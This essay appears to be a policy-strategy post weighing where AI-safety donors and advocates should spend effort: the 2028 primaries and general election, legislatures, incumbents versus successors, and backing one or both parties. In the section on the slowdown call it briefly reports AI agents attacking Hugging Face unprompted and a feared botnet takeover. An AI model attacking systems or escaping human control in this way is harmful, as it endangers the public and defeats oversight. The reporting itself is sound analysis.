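In the longest reply to Herd, a commenter argued that AI will not decide many primary votes, citing a poll in which about a third of voters named the economy as their most important issue and 7% named immigration, while AI did not appear. Herd conceded that the post should have been more conditional, but noted that voters' top concerns are so scattered that AI would not have to grow much as an issue to match immigration. In another poll, by Reuters/Ipsos, which Hashim and colleagues cite, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Herd also compared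 the present with January 2020, when few people expected governments to respond to Covid as drastically as they did two months later. This shows that opinion can change quickly, but most issues that activists expect to become major public concerns never do.

Democratic primary voters seem more interested in AI than the country as a whole. Hart Research polled 3,011 of them in the six early states around the midterms. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that 91% said the nominee should have a plan for AI, 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 83% said candidates should refuse AI companies' money. Alex Bores's nonprofit, Who Decides, presented the results at its own event for party strategists. The poll is weak evidence of how much these voters care about AI, because few people would tell a pollster that a candidate should have no plan. It may still influence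 candidates, since refusing the industry's money is an easy promise to make if 83% of the primary electorate wants it.

Another objection is that the presidential race leaves little room for an unknown candidate. One commenter noted that prediction markets gave a more than 80% chance that the next president would be one of 10 to 20 known contenders. In August, the prediction market Kalshi gave JD Vance 22%, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Marco Rubio 13% each, Jon Ossoff 11% and Gavin Newsom 9%. *Democrats are most excited to support three candidates for 2028* (Wolf, 2026) describes the race as the most open since 2008, but it is still a race among famous politicians. Herd accepted the objection and said it would be better to persuade contenders who could already win.

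This changes the calculation, because the aim is now to change what a president would do rather than who becomes president. Suppose a year of briefings persuaded a contender with an 11% chance of winning to adopt slightly better policies, and that those policies made a good transition 0.1 percentage points more likely if the contender won and their decisions determined the outcome. The value would be 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.001, or 22 in a million. That is nearly three times the value of the general-election effort, and briefings cost much less than winning 3,400 votes in Pennsylvania.

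The argument's weak point is its assumption that briefings can do this. Herd thinks that politicians who say they are worried tend to become worried, especially once they hire people who are. The longest reply was more skeptical. It argued that successful politicians have learned to tune out the many groups convinced that their own cause matters most, and it recommended starting with harms that have already happened. Vance has read *AI 2027* and still opposes most regulation, so getting a politician to study the arguments is not enough.

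### What if the campaign makes AI partisan?

Another commenter argued that a presidential candidate would do great harm to AI safety by mentioning it in a speech, because the candidate would use it to attack the other side, which would then reject it. At present the issue is not associated with either party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, that the concern crosses party lines, and that few people think either party handles AI better. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

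Politicians are dividing over AI faster than voters are. In September, Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the presidential race. Voters often adopt their party leaders' views on subjects they haven't thought much about, so the present agreement among voters may not last.

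The four factors show why this danger deserves more attention than it usually gets. The benefit of the illustrative campaign is a four-point difference between the candidates multiplied by a tenth of a point of influence, or 0.004 points. Suppose the campaign also makes the opponent slightly more hostile to safety, and the opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That hostility would cancel the whole benefit if it made a good transition 0.008 points less likely under the opponent, which is one five-hundredth of the difference between the candidates.

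A campaign of a few million dollars would probably have only a tiny effect on party attitudes too, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. But an ad that wins 3,400 votes by calling the other party the party of killer AI could easily do more harm than good. Herd's answer is to put extra work into conservative audiences. The danger is also somewhat lower in a primary, because candidates mostly attack members of their own party.

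### How do other contests compare?

The same $3.4 million could go to other races. The table assumes $1,000 a vote in general elections, and its figures for timing, control and difference are guesses.

| Contest | Timing | Control | Difference | Influence | Chances in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, general election | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 8 |
| President, one party's primary | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 10 |
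| US House seats | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.9 |
| State legislative seats | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.6 |

For the primary, the table assumes that the money raises a candidate's chance of nomination by half a point, five times its effect in the general election, and that the nominee then wins half the time. It also assumes that rivals within a party differ half as much as the two nominees would. If they differed by the full four points, as Herd's argument suggests they might, the result would be 20 in a million. If primary voters were as hard to persuade as general election voters, it would be 2 in a million. The primary's small lead over the general election therefore means very little.

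Spending in the first primary states might be more effective than average. In *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, Knight and Schiff (2010) used daily polls from 2004 to study how John Kerry's surprise early wins took votes from Howard Dean. They found that early voters had up to five times the influence of late ones. But the political scientist Josh Clinton found that the order of the states did not affect who won the 2016 nominations (*The momentum myth*, Vanderbilt University, 2019). One possible reason is that voters learn more from early results about a little-known candidate than about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. If so, early spending would help little-known candidates most.

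The figures for the House and the state legislatures use a historical average. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) found that one in 89,000 votes in congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. The working-paper version drew on 16,577 congressional and 40,036 state returns. At those rates, 3,400 votes would raise a House candidate's chance of winning by 3.8 points and a state legislative candidate's by about 23 points. Split evenly across ten state legislative races, they would raise each candidate's chance by about 2.3 points.

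A single House member has far less power than a president. The table assumes that Congress settles 30% of the critical decisions and that one seat changes the result on one in a hundred of those. In a House with a majority of two or three, the seat would matter much more. A House term is also only two years, so the table's timing figure is half the one for a president. A senator elected in 2028 would serve until January 2035, and Senate races can be extremely close. Al Franken won Minnesota's 2008 race by 312 votes out of about 2.8 million, after a recount that lasted months.

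For contests without an electoral college, such as Senate and governor's races, the philosopher Toby Ord has found a simple lower limit on the chance that one vote decides the result, which Gelman (2024) describes in *A new argument for estimating the probability*. It assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. If the underdog has probability *u* of winning, that probability is spread over vote shares from 50% to 100%, so its average density is *u* ÷ 0.5, or 2*u*. Because the peak is on the favorite's side, the density at an exact tie must be at least as high as that average. With *n* voters, the chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least about 2*u*/*n*. For a race with a million voters and an underdog with a 25% chance, it is at least about 1 in 2 million.

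Ord's formula also shows why large and small contests can be similarly worthwhile. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter but usually gives the winner power over more people, and these effects roughly cancel. For AI, an office deserves attention when its power over developers is large compared with the number of people who elect it. The legislatures of California and New York qualify because both have passed laws on frontier models and a few tens of thousands of votes can decide a seat.

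The table probably undervalues such seats, because it counts a legislator only as one vote among many. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and co-writing a bill is worth much more than voting for it. If backing such a legislator were worth ten times as much as backing an ordinary one, the result would be about 6 in a million, close to the presidential figure. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides were spending on the 2026 state races. If this continues, votes there will become more expensive.

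### Hasn't every election been the most important one?

At nearly every election, campaigns tell supporters that this one is the most important yet, because the claim raises money. Lehane has already likened 2028 to 1932, and the forum writers of 2024 said much the same about that year's race. A skeptic could reasonably ask why anyone should believe it this time.

The claim that the coming election matters most could be true several times in a row. If AI becomes more powerful every year and governments keep putting off the critical decisions, each election will matter more than the last until someone makes them. But the shares of those decisions assigned to each term can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who thought in 2024 that Trump's term would contain 70% of the critical decisions can't now give more than 30% to the next term without explaining what changed. They could fairly say that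 the decisions haven't arrived yet, but they can't just move the date back four years whenever their side loses an election.

If the estimate of 8 in a million is right and no other use of the money does better, the effort in 2028 is worthwhile even if the 2032 election turns out to matter more. The comparison with 2032 is relevant mainly to a donor who could save the money until then. Under the shortest forecasts, there is only a small chance that important decisions will come after January 2033, which is a reason for that donor not to wait.

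### How sure can anyone be about which candidate is better?

All the estimates so far assume that the donor backs the right candidate. If the donor is wrong, the effort does as much harm as it would have done good. If the donor has a probability *q* of being right, the expected value is 2*q* − 1 times the original figure. A donor who is 75% sure gets half that figure, or 4 in a million. At 60%, the value falls to 1.6 in a million, and at 50% it is zero.

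Sixty percent may be realistic for some likely 2028 matchups. Ocasio-Cortez wants to halt data center construction, but according to one of Herd's commenters she regards AI as a bubble. Vance takes the technology very seriously and wants America to build it faster than China. A president who slows AI down for reasons unrelated to catastrophe might be safer than one who understands the danger and races anyway. But that president might drop the restriction as soon as unions and local residents were satisfied.

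Neyman would have been surprised to find the estimate of a Pennsylvania vote's influence off by more than a factor of five. But the estimate of how good the result would be for the world might have been off by a factor of a hundred, or even had the wrong sign. Political scientists have spent decades refining estimates of influence, but for AI, influence may be the least uncertain of the four factors.

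In *On the probability of being decisive* (2012), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that the more likely a vote is to matter, the stronger the voter's duty to choose well, and that if Gelman's figures are right, most Americans ought to abstain. That seems too strict for ordinary voters, whose mistakes partly cancel out. The argument applies better to a donor whose money moves thousands of votes in one direction.

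Such a donor can reduce this uncertainty. Going from 60% to 75% sure makes the same campaign two and a half times as valuable, and costs far less than increasing the budget by that much. Candidates will spend 2027 asking for money and answering questions, so a donor could ask each of them who would run AI policy in the White House, and whether they would keep a limit on training if China refused to match it.

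## Should effort go to the people in office now or to their likely successors?

A donor who spends 2027 questioning presidential candidates is trying to influence a government that won't take office until January 2029. The same money and staff could go toward influencing the government that exists now. The case for betting on incumbents has three premises:

1. Governments may have to make many of the critical decisions before 20 January 2029.
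2. Only the people in office at the time can make them.
3. Whatever those people do early also shapes what their successors inherit.

Forecasts differ on whether the decisions will come that early. Beall, a former Pentagon official, said in May 2025 that the country had perhaps 1,000 days to act. Counted from the end of that month, the 1,000 days end in late February 2028, almost 11 months before Trump leaves. The AI Futures Project's latest dates fit that deadline, but Erdil's median of 2040 is much later.

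Almost by definition, only officeholders can make the decisions, but many of them will be replaced before the president is. A new Congress is about to take its seats, and cabinet members often leave in the last two years of a presidency. Others may move up. Kalshi's August odds give a 35% chance that the next president will be Vance or Secretary of State Rubio, so briefing the administration partly means briefing its successors. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats Vance's half-skeptical remarks about AI as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. A politician preparing to run has reason to take meetings on AI but also to avoid promising anything expensive.

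Early work most clearly helps later officeholders when it takes years to finish. A president who wants to inspect Chinese data centers in 2029 will need monitoring equipment and officials who understand it. Before Trump's second inauguration, Brundage pointed out in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that the AI Safety Institute, then the government's main source of AI expertise, had only about ten research scientists. Experts who join the government in 2027 could brief a new president in 2029, if that president keeps them.

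The argument also depends on whether outsiders can change what the incumbents do. This administration may be unusually hard to persuade, in which case lobbying it may achieve little even if it makes all the important decisions. Meanwhile, likely candidates are already asking people such as Bores for advice, and whoever advises the winning campaign on AI in 2027 has a fair chance of a White House job in 2029.

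Close association with Trump could also backfire after a change of party, especially now that Democrats are making anxiety about AI part of their 2028 message. The reverse can happen too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and a California judge found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

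### How to divide the effort

Neither case implies that all the effort should go to one government. Suppose that results grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the work has twice the effect. Let *w* be the share of critical decisions that falls to the incumbents, *v* the share that falls to their successors, and *e* how persuadable the incumbents are compared with the successors. The incumbents should then get this share of the effort:

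(*ew*)² ÷ [(*ew*)² + *v*²]

The table applies the formula to the illustrative timelines used earlier to value the 2028 election.

| Timelines | Decisions in Trump's term | Decisions in the next term | Effort for incumbents, if equally persuadable | Effort for incumbents, if half as persuadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 65% | 25% | 87% | 63% |
| Intermediate | 35% | 40% | 43% | 16% |
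| Longer | 10% | 35% | 8% | 2% |

On much shorter timelines, most of the effort should go to incumbents even if they are only half as persuadable as their successors. On intermediate timelines, the best split depends heavily on how persuadable incumbents are, which people have studied far less than when AGI will arrive. It also depends on how much of the work on incumbents carries over to their successors. If a third of it does, the incumbents' share of the effort rises from 43% to 59%.

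Comparisons of how persuadable politicians are should account for the chance that a contender never takes office. Trump is already president, so persuading a contender with an 11% chance of winning is worth about a ninth as much as persuading him, if both would face the same decisions. Working with a party's policy advisers is less risky, because they can join another campaign when their candidate drops out.

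### Reasons to act on short or long timelines

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum posed a broader version of this choice, asking which timelines people can influence most as well as which are most likely. One reason to focus on short timelines is that if AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on making it safe, so each of them matters more. The writer also thought that the world was not taking a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously. That is less true since September, when several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But contacts inside the administration may still be scarce. In early 2025, another forum writer thought that people worried about AI had few allies close to Trump, if any. Scarcity makes each contact more valuable, but it may also mean that the administration isn't interested.

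Another reason is that it is easier to guess which companies will build AGI in 2027, and who will be in office then, than to guess the same for 2037. This helps in deciding whom to meet but not in predicting how they will respond. For example, Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails on 14 September, and 15 days later he had six companies sign an accord on safety controls.

People also disagree about whether to focus on the most dangerous scenarios. Suppose short timelines have a 30% chance of being right and carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, while longer timelines carry a 2% risk. Short timelines then account for 3 of the 4.4 percentage points of total risk, which is a reason to concentrate on them.

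Someone much more pessimistic could reach the opposite conclusion. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases, a little extra effort raises a chance *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). The same effort then adds about 2.8 times as many percentage points to a 50% chance as to a 10% chance. Someone who thinks humanity would almost certainly fail on short timelines should therefore prepare for longer ones, where extra effort could make more difference.

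The option-value argument is that switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, because if AGI is late there will be time to make a new plan. This is true of a research team but less true of a lobbying group, whose reputation may take years to change even if it can change its plan in a week.

However, some international agreements and movements that grow by recruitment have serial dependencies, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If institutions are that slow, campaigners who want a president to sign something in 2029 have to start well before then.

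If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI, preparing for a later government may also be more realistic. But this assumes that the later government will be easier to persuade, and Vance, Trump's vice president, was the favorite in the August betting.

### Can the long-timeline work wait?

One reply to the forum post gives an argument that seems to settle the matter. People should do the work for short timelines first, because it has to happen now if timelines are short, while the work for long timelines can be done later with little lost. The other forum writer similarly reasoned that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could be enough to make that scenario a top priority.

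Except for work that has its own deadline, the argument for waiting is sound. For example, a plan for taxing the profits of AI companies in the 2030s may be no harder to write in 2029 than in 2027, and whoever writes it would know more by then.

Candidate education is the clearest counterexample. Suppose a group spends all of 2027 and 2028 on Trump's officials and turns to the next president in January 2029. By then the winner will have made promises to voters and donors and chosen most of the senior staff. Educating candidates is useful mainly if the critical decisions come after Trump leaves office, but the best time to do it is while he is still president.

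Coalition building can't wait either, because it compounds. A coalition that starts with ten organizations and grows by half each year will have about 34 after three years. If it starts two years later, it will have 15 by the same date. Money can't always make up the difference, because a union and a church group that have never worked together need time to decide whether they trust each other.

The argument therefore works as a tiebreaker between tasks that are about equally useful. If only one of them can be done later, it makes sense to do the other first.

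### What happened to the advice of 2024 and 2025

Soon after the 2024 election, writers on the Effective Altruism Forum advised AI safety groups to look for ideas that also served national security. Closer monitoring of the chip supply, for example, would reduce smuggling to China and help the government learn to oversee AI. Better security at AI companies would protect American inventions and make dangerous models harder to steal. The writers advised against proposals that directly conflicted with American security or economic interests, and thought Trump was unlikely to sign a treaty purely about safety.

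Brundage gave similar advice and made more detailed proposals, including a federal safety law to replace a growing patchwork of state laws, prizes for safety research, and chip exports to authoritarian countries on condition that the chips carry location trackers. By early 2025, the other forum writer was recommending networking with the administration or working in it. The writer thought that both appeals to the American left and a national version of the safety bill that Newsom vetoed had become less promising, at least in the near term.

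Some of the forecasts behind this advice were accurate. The post-election writers expected policies that favored industry self-regulation, which fairly describes the September accord. They also expected security interests to dominate any rules, and the June 2026 order on frontier models was about hacking and assigned the testing to the National Security Agency.

Other forecasts by the same writers were poor. They expected Trump to maintain and escalate chip export controls, but he withdrew Biden's main rule in May 2025. They thought the Defense Department might become a key ally once there was a credible threat to national security. Instead, it excluded Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Officials who become convinced that a model is powerful may want to control it more than to make it safe.

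It is hard to tell how much difference the security framing made, because officials would probably have treated a model unusually good at hacking as a security matter whatever advocates had called it.

The writer from early 2025 gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate, and warned against alienating the left. The Democrats won both chambers. Any group that built only Republican contacts now won't know the people who are about to chair congressional committees.

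### The slowdown call and the White House accord

Amodei gave two reasons when he called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. The first was that progress had accelerated since the summer as AI did more of the work of building AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, unprompted. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

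The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed with Amodei's concerns.

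Trump did not. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he said the next day that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Taken literally, this would make safety depend entirely on who is president, which is a good reason to care about the successor.

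Vance was more guarded. He felt "a little bit weird" about so many companies begging for regulation, but said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently.

Beall suggested in 2025 that Trump might be "uniquely positioned" to reach a treaty on AGI with China. But in the first reactions to a proposed AI slowdown, Trump called it a conspiracy that helps China, and Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao 2026). Each side thought a slowdown would benefit the other. Negotiators could try to solve this with a deal that binds both, but they would first have to persuade both governments to discuss one.

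David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening. He thought they were partly worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down alone. But rivals that want to agree on limits would probably need the government's help because of antitrust law.

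On 29 September, Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign the accord. Basu describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were, thanks to Trump, accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

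The administration did follow up. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
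|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31 and having the work start the next summer. Nothing in the table would slow AI development. Still, less than two years after Trump repealed Biden's AI order, his officials were setting dates for safety audits.

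### Did advocacy cause any of this?

The timing suggests that incidents and new capabilities influenced the administration more than advocacy did. In 2025, the administration received plenty of advice to take safety seriously but mostly deregulated. It drafted its order on frontier models only after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The Hugging Face attack followed in July and the accord in September. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far.

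The commitments themselves also support this. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls address what had gone wrong over the summer, but the commitments leave out the slower pace that was Amodei's central request in his essay.

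But advocacy probably affected which response the White House chose. People had already worked out and defended proposals for outside evaluators and independent oversight, and the companies were ready to accept them. Amodei's first step was a stronger version, in which evaluators would have nearly as much access as employees. Without those proposals, Trump might have done nothing, or just given intelligence agencies earlier access to the models. Advocates also helped make the incidents matter. Coxon's resignation in September probably did more than any report to bring the risks to politicians' attention.

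The election may also have mattered. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, when Democrats were attacking him over AI and most adults thought the technology was developing too fast. A ceremony with the heads of the largest AI companies was an easy way to respond to the criticism.

There are too few cases to put a percentage on advocacy's influence. The record best fits the view that incidents determine when this administration acts, while the proposals officials already have influence what it does. If so, another year of general warnings would achieve little. It would be more useful to have a detailed rule ready for the next incident and to make sure companies have to report incidents.

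### What a divided government can offer

From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president. In September, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. The new majority is more eager to regulate, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature. To override a veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump is more likely to sign a bill that puts his own accord into law than one with Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period. Congress could also attach a modest rule to a bill he badly wants, such as the defense budget.

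Congress can do a lot without passing a new law. Committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena companies, and the Senate can question nominees for senior posts before voting on them. The January deadlines fall four weeks into the new Congress. A committee could ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and when the results will be ready. The companies made their promises to Trump, who may not check closely whether they keep them, but they would find it awkward to admit at a public hearing that they had done nothing.

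The president can act quickly through export orders and can hold talks with China. He can also tighten the accord without a vote by asking the companies for a deadline for finishing the audits.

Courts can decide how much of the government's AI policy is legal, though they can't write safety rules. If a judge rules that using a model online isn't an export, Trump and his successor will both lose the power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Advocates can't lobby judges, but they can file briefs explaining how the models work.

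Focusing on incumbents will therefore mean working with two sides that want to embarrass each other. A group that helps a Democratic committee prepare hostile questions may then struggle to get a White House meeting.

### Who should do which work?

People who agree on timelines can still sensibly do different jobs, because they have different skills and contacts. The forum writer suggested that employees of frontier developers and officials in key posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

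Employees can change a company's safety practices without waiting for a law, and they know things the government doesn't. Sacks admitted in September that he doesn't see what the companies see in their laboratories. An engineer who can show officials what a model did in a test may persuade them more easily than someone with a forecast could.

Chief executives are worse placed to make the public case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf and Vance both distrust companies that offer to help write the rules, though Karpf wants outsiders to regulate the industry and Vance fears that regulation would benefit it.

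Independent evaluators have the most urgent job, since six companies have to hire auditors by the end of the month. Few people know how to test whether a model would evade human control, so those who do could insist on access to unreleased models and the right to publish what they find. They will have more bargaining power before they sign a contract than after.

Former military officers, intelligence officials and Republican staff are well suited to work with the administration. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so a background in security should help. Beall urged technologists to take positions of authority in government instead of only advising it. A career official who joins an agency in 2027 could still be there under the next president.

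People with Democratic contacts could use them when committees hire staff this winter and when presidential campaigns start hiring in the spring. Campaign work may suit young people better than the forum writer's advice implies. A graduate who spends 2027 writing a candidate's AI policy could be working in the White House less than two years later.

Policy specialists in other countries have less access to both the current US administration and the next one. The forum writer thought their work would matter more on medium and longer timelines, because countries such as Britain and France might then have time to gain some influence over how AI develops. They can still help sooner by testing methods for inspecting data centers, which a president of either party would need before signing an agreement with China.

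## Is it better to back one party or both?

From January, a group that wants a federal AI law will need votes from a Democratic Congress and the signature of a Republican president. After the 2028 election, the group may have to persuade different people in both Congress and the White House. It can build relations with both parties, or concentrate on the one it prefers or expects to win.

Whether to back one party or both depends on what the group wants. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, distinguish two motives for giving to campaigns: an electoral motive, to change who wins, and an influence motive, to change what the winner does. A donor with an electoral motive has no reason to back both sides of the same race, because the gifts cancel out, but one who wants influence may well do so.

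In their model, two parties compete for seats in a parliament. Their positions are fixed on some issues, such as abortion, and on the rest they adopt whatever wins them the most seats. Informed voters choose based on what the parties propose, while campaign spending can sway uninformed voters. Each interest group tells each party how much it would give for each possible platform. The party then weighs the informed voters it would lose by pleasing the group against the uninformed voters it could win with the group's money.

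In this model, a group has reason to give to every party that might end up making policy, and to give more to the likely winner. It seldom has reason to give extra just to help its favorite win, because everyone who prefers that party would benefit from the extra money. Most groups therefore leave that spending to whichever group has the most at stake.

In the model, a gift has to compensate a party for the votes a policy would lose, so popular policies require smaller gifts. Most Americans want stricter rules on AI, so a safety group should be able to win a party's support for less than a company that wants light regulation. But the model assumes that the parties have no fixed position on the policy. If opposing AI regulation became part of being a Republican, gifts would no longer change the party's position, and only the electoral motive for giving would remain. The case for backing both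 parties therefore depends on AI not becoming a partisan issue like abortion.

### What donors get from members of Congress

It is hard to show that money influences legislators, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoids this problem with a field experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from the same party, to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns. The emails described the attendees as local campaign donors in 64 randomly chosen offices and as local constituents in the other 127.

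| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to whether anyone senior came. Eight of the 64 offices that saw the word offered a chief of staff or the member in person, compared with three of the 127 that didn't. These numbers are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

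The email did not say that the visitors had donated to that member. Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators may meet donors to other campaigns because they hope for a donation later or want to discourage them from funding an opponent. That would help a group that has mostly supported one party and now needs a meeting with the other. But the experiment did not test that case, since CREDO wrote to only one party and claimed to speak for each member's base. It also provides almost no evidence about votes. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two experimental groups.

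Many business donors behave as if they want access. *Financial Incumbency Advantage*, a study of the House and state legislatures, in effect compared seats a party barely won with seats it barely lost. It found that holding a seat raises a party's share of the donations there by 20 to 25 percentage points, mainly because of groups that seek access. Cox and Magar (1999) estimated in *How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?* that around 1994, belonging to the House majority was worth about $36,000 per member in donations from corporate and trade committees.

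Many business donors move their money quickly when power changes hands. *Money in Exile* (Powell 2014) found that when legislators lost their committee seats because their party had lost an election, the industries that the committee regulated cut their donations to those legislators and gave to the committee's new members from the other party instead. After Democrats won Congress in 2006, the 50 largest corporate political action committees, which had favored Republicans for years, gave 55% of their money to Democrats in the first two months of 2007, according to Roll Call's *PACs' New World* (2007). These donors switched to the winner after the election, which is different from backing both sides before it. Not all businesses do this. *Business Interests and the Party Coalitions* found that more than a third of economic sectors clearly lean toward one party, usually the Republicans.

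Some evidence also suggests that giving equally to both parties achieves little. Selling (2023), in *Either with Us or Against Us*, compared 5,578 positions that companies took on 745 bills with how members of Congress voted. Members were more likely to vote with a company whose donations favored their party, even if it had given them nothing personally, and members of the other party were less likely to, by almost as much. Companies that gave equally to both parties could expect little goodwill from members they had not funded. The study was observational, and some companies may have given to a party because it was about to vote their way. But the pattern is plausible in a Congress where each party votes as a bloc and cares above all about winning a majority.

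### When does hedging pay?

Suppose a group has 10 units of effort to use before an election that either party is equally likely to win. If influence grows with the square root of effort, putting five units into each party gives the group √5, or about 2.24, units of influence whoever wins. Putting all 10 into one party gives it √10, or about 3.16, if that party wins and nothing if it loses, for an average of 1.58. Splitting is better because the first few units of effort with a party add the most influence.

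Now suppose a party ignores anyone who has put in fewer than eight units. Splitting then achieves nothing, while backing one party still gives the group a 50% chance of influence. Selling's results suggest that the party the group didn't back may also work against it. The table assumes, as a rough reading of "almost as much", that this party does 90% as much harm as the favored party would have done good.

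| Assumption | Split evenly | Back one party |
|---|---|---|
| Influence grows with the square root of effort | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| Same, but parties ignore anyone below eight units | 0 | 1.58 |
| Square root, and the other party retaliates | 2.24 | 0.16 |
| Eight-unit minimum, and the other party retaliates | 0 | 0.16 |

The figure of 2.24 with retaliation is a generous estimate of what splitting gains, because Selling's even-handed companies gained little. But the table shows that backing one party is a poor bet in an even race if the other party retaliates. Backing one party is clearly better only when the minimum is high and there is little retaliation.

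The odds of winning matter too. With no minimum and no retaliation, backing one party beats an even split only if that party has more than a 71% chance of winning. The best division is usually between those two. A party with a 60% chance, for example, should get 69% of the effort.

A group could also save its 10 units until after the election and spend them all on the winner, as the corporate committees did in 2007. This would guarantee it 3.16, which is better than anything in the table. A company that lobbies about taxes can safely wait because Congress returns to the subject every year. Waiting is riskier for AI policy because a critical decision could come within months of the inauguration and because, as with candidate education, late effort achieves less. Waiting beats splitting only if effort after the election is at least 71% as effective as effort before it.

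Both strategies have worked for Washington lobbying firms. NOTUS's *Trump 2.0 Shakes Up K Street Power Balance* reports that bipartisan firms withstood much of the disruption when Trump replaced Biden. But CGCN, a Republican-only firm with many staff from Trump's first administration, earned over $18.9 million from federal lobbying in 2025, almost twice its $9.7 million the year before. A firm that specializes in one party can do very well while that party governs, but the presidency has changed party at each of the last three elections, and the Republicans lost Congress in 2026.

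### Which case does AI policy resemble?

Whether to back one party or both depends on the work. Explaining to a congressional office how evaluators test a model takes one or two experts and an afternoon, and an office gains more from its first good briefing than from its fifth. A group can brief both parties without paying for anyone's campaign. Furnas, LaPira and Brock (2025), in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs*, found very little overlap between the organizations that lobby and those that spend on elections.

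Becoming a trusted part of a party's coalition is more like the case with an eight-unit minimum. In *The Flood*, a mid-2026 essay, Leicht argues that money does little good in Washington until an organization has been there for a while, hired senior people with a reputation and tested its messages. After that, the returns fall. Leicht thinks that once a well-funded group has convinced a presidential candidate and a handful of lawmakers, extra money goes mostly into trying to win elections, which is much harder.

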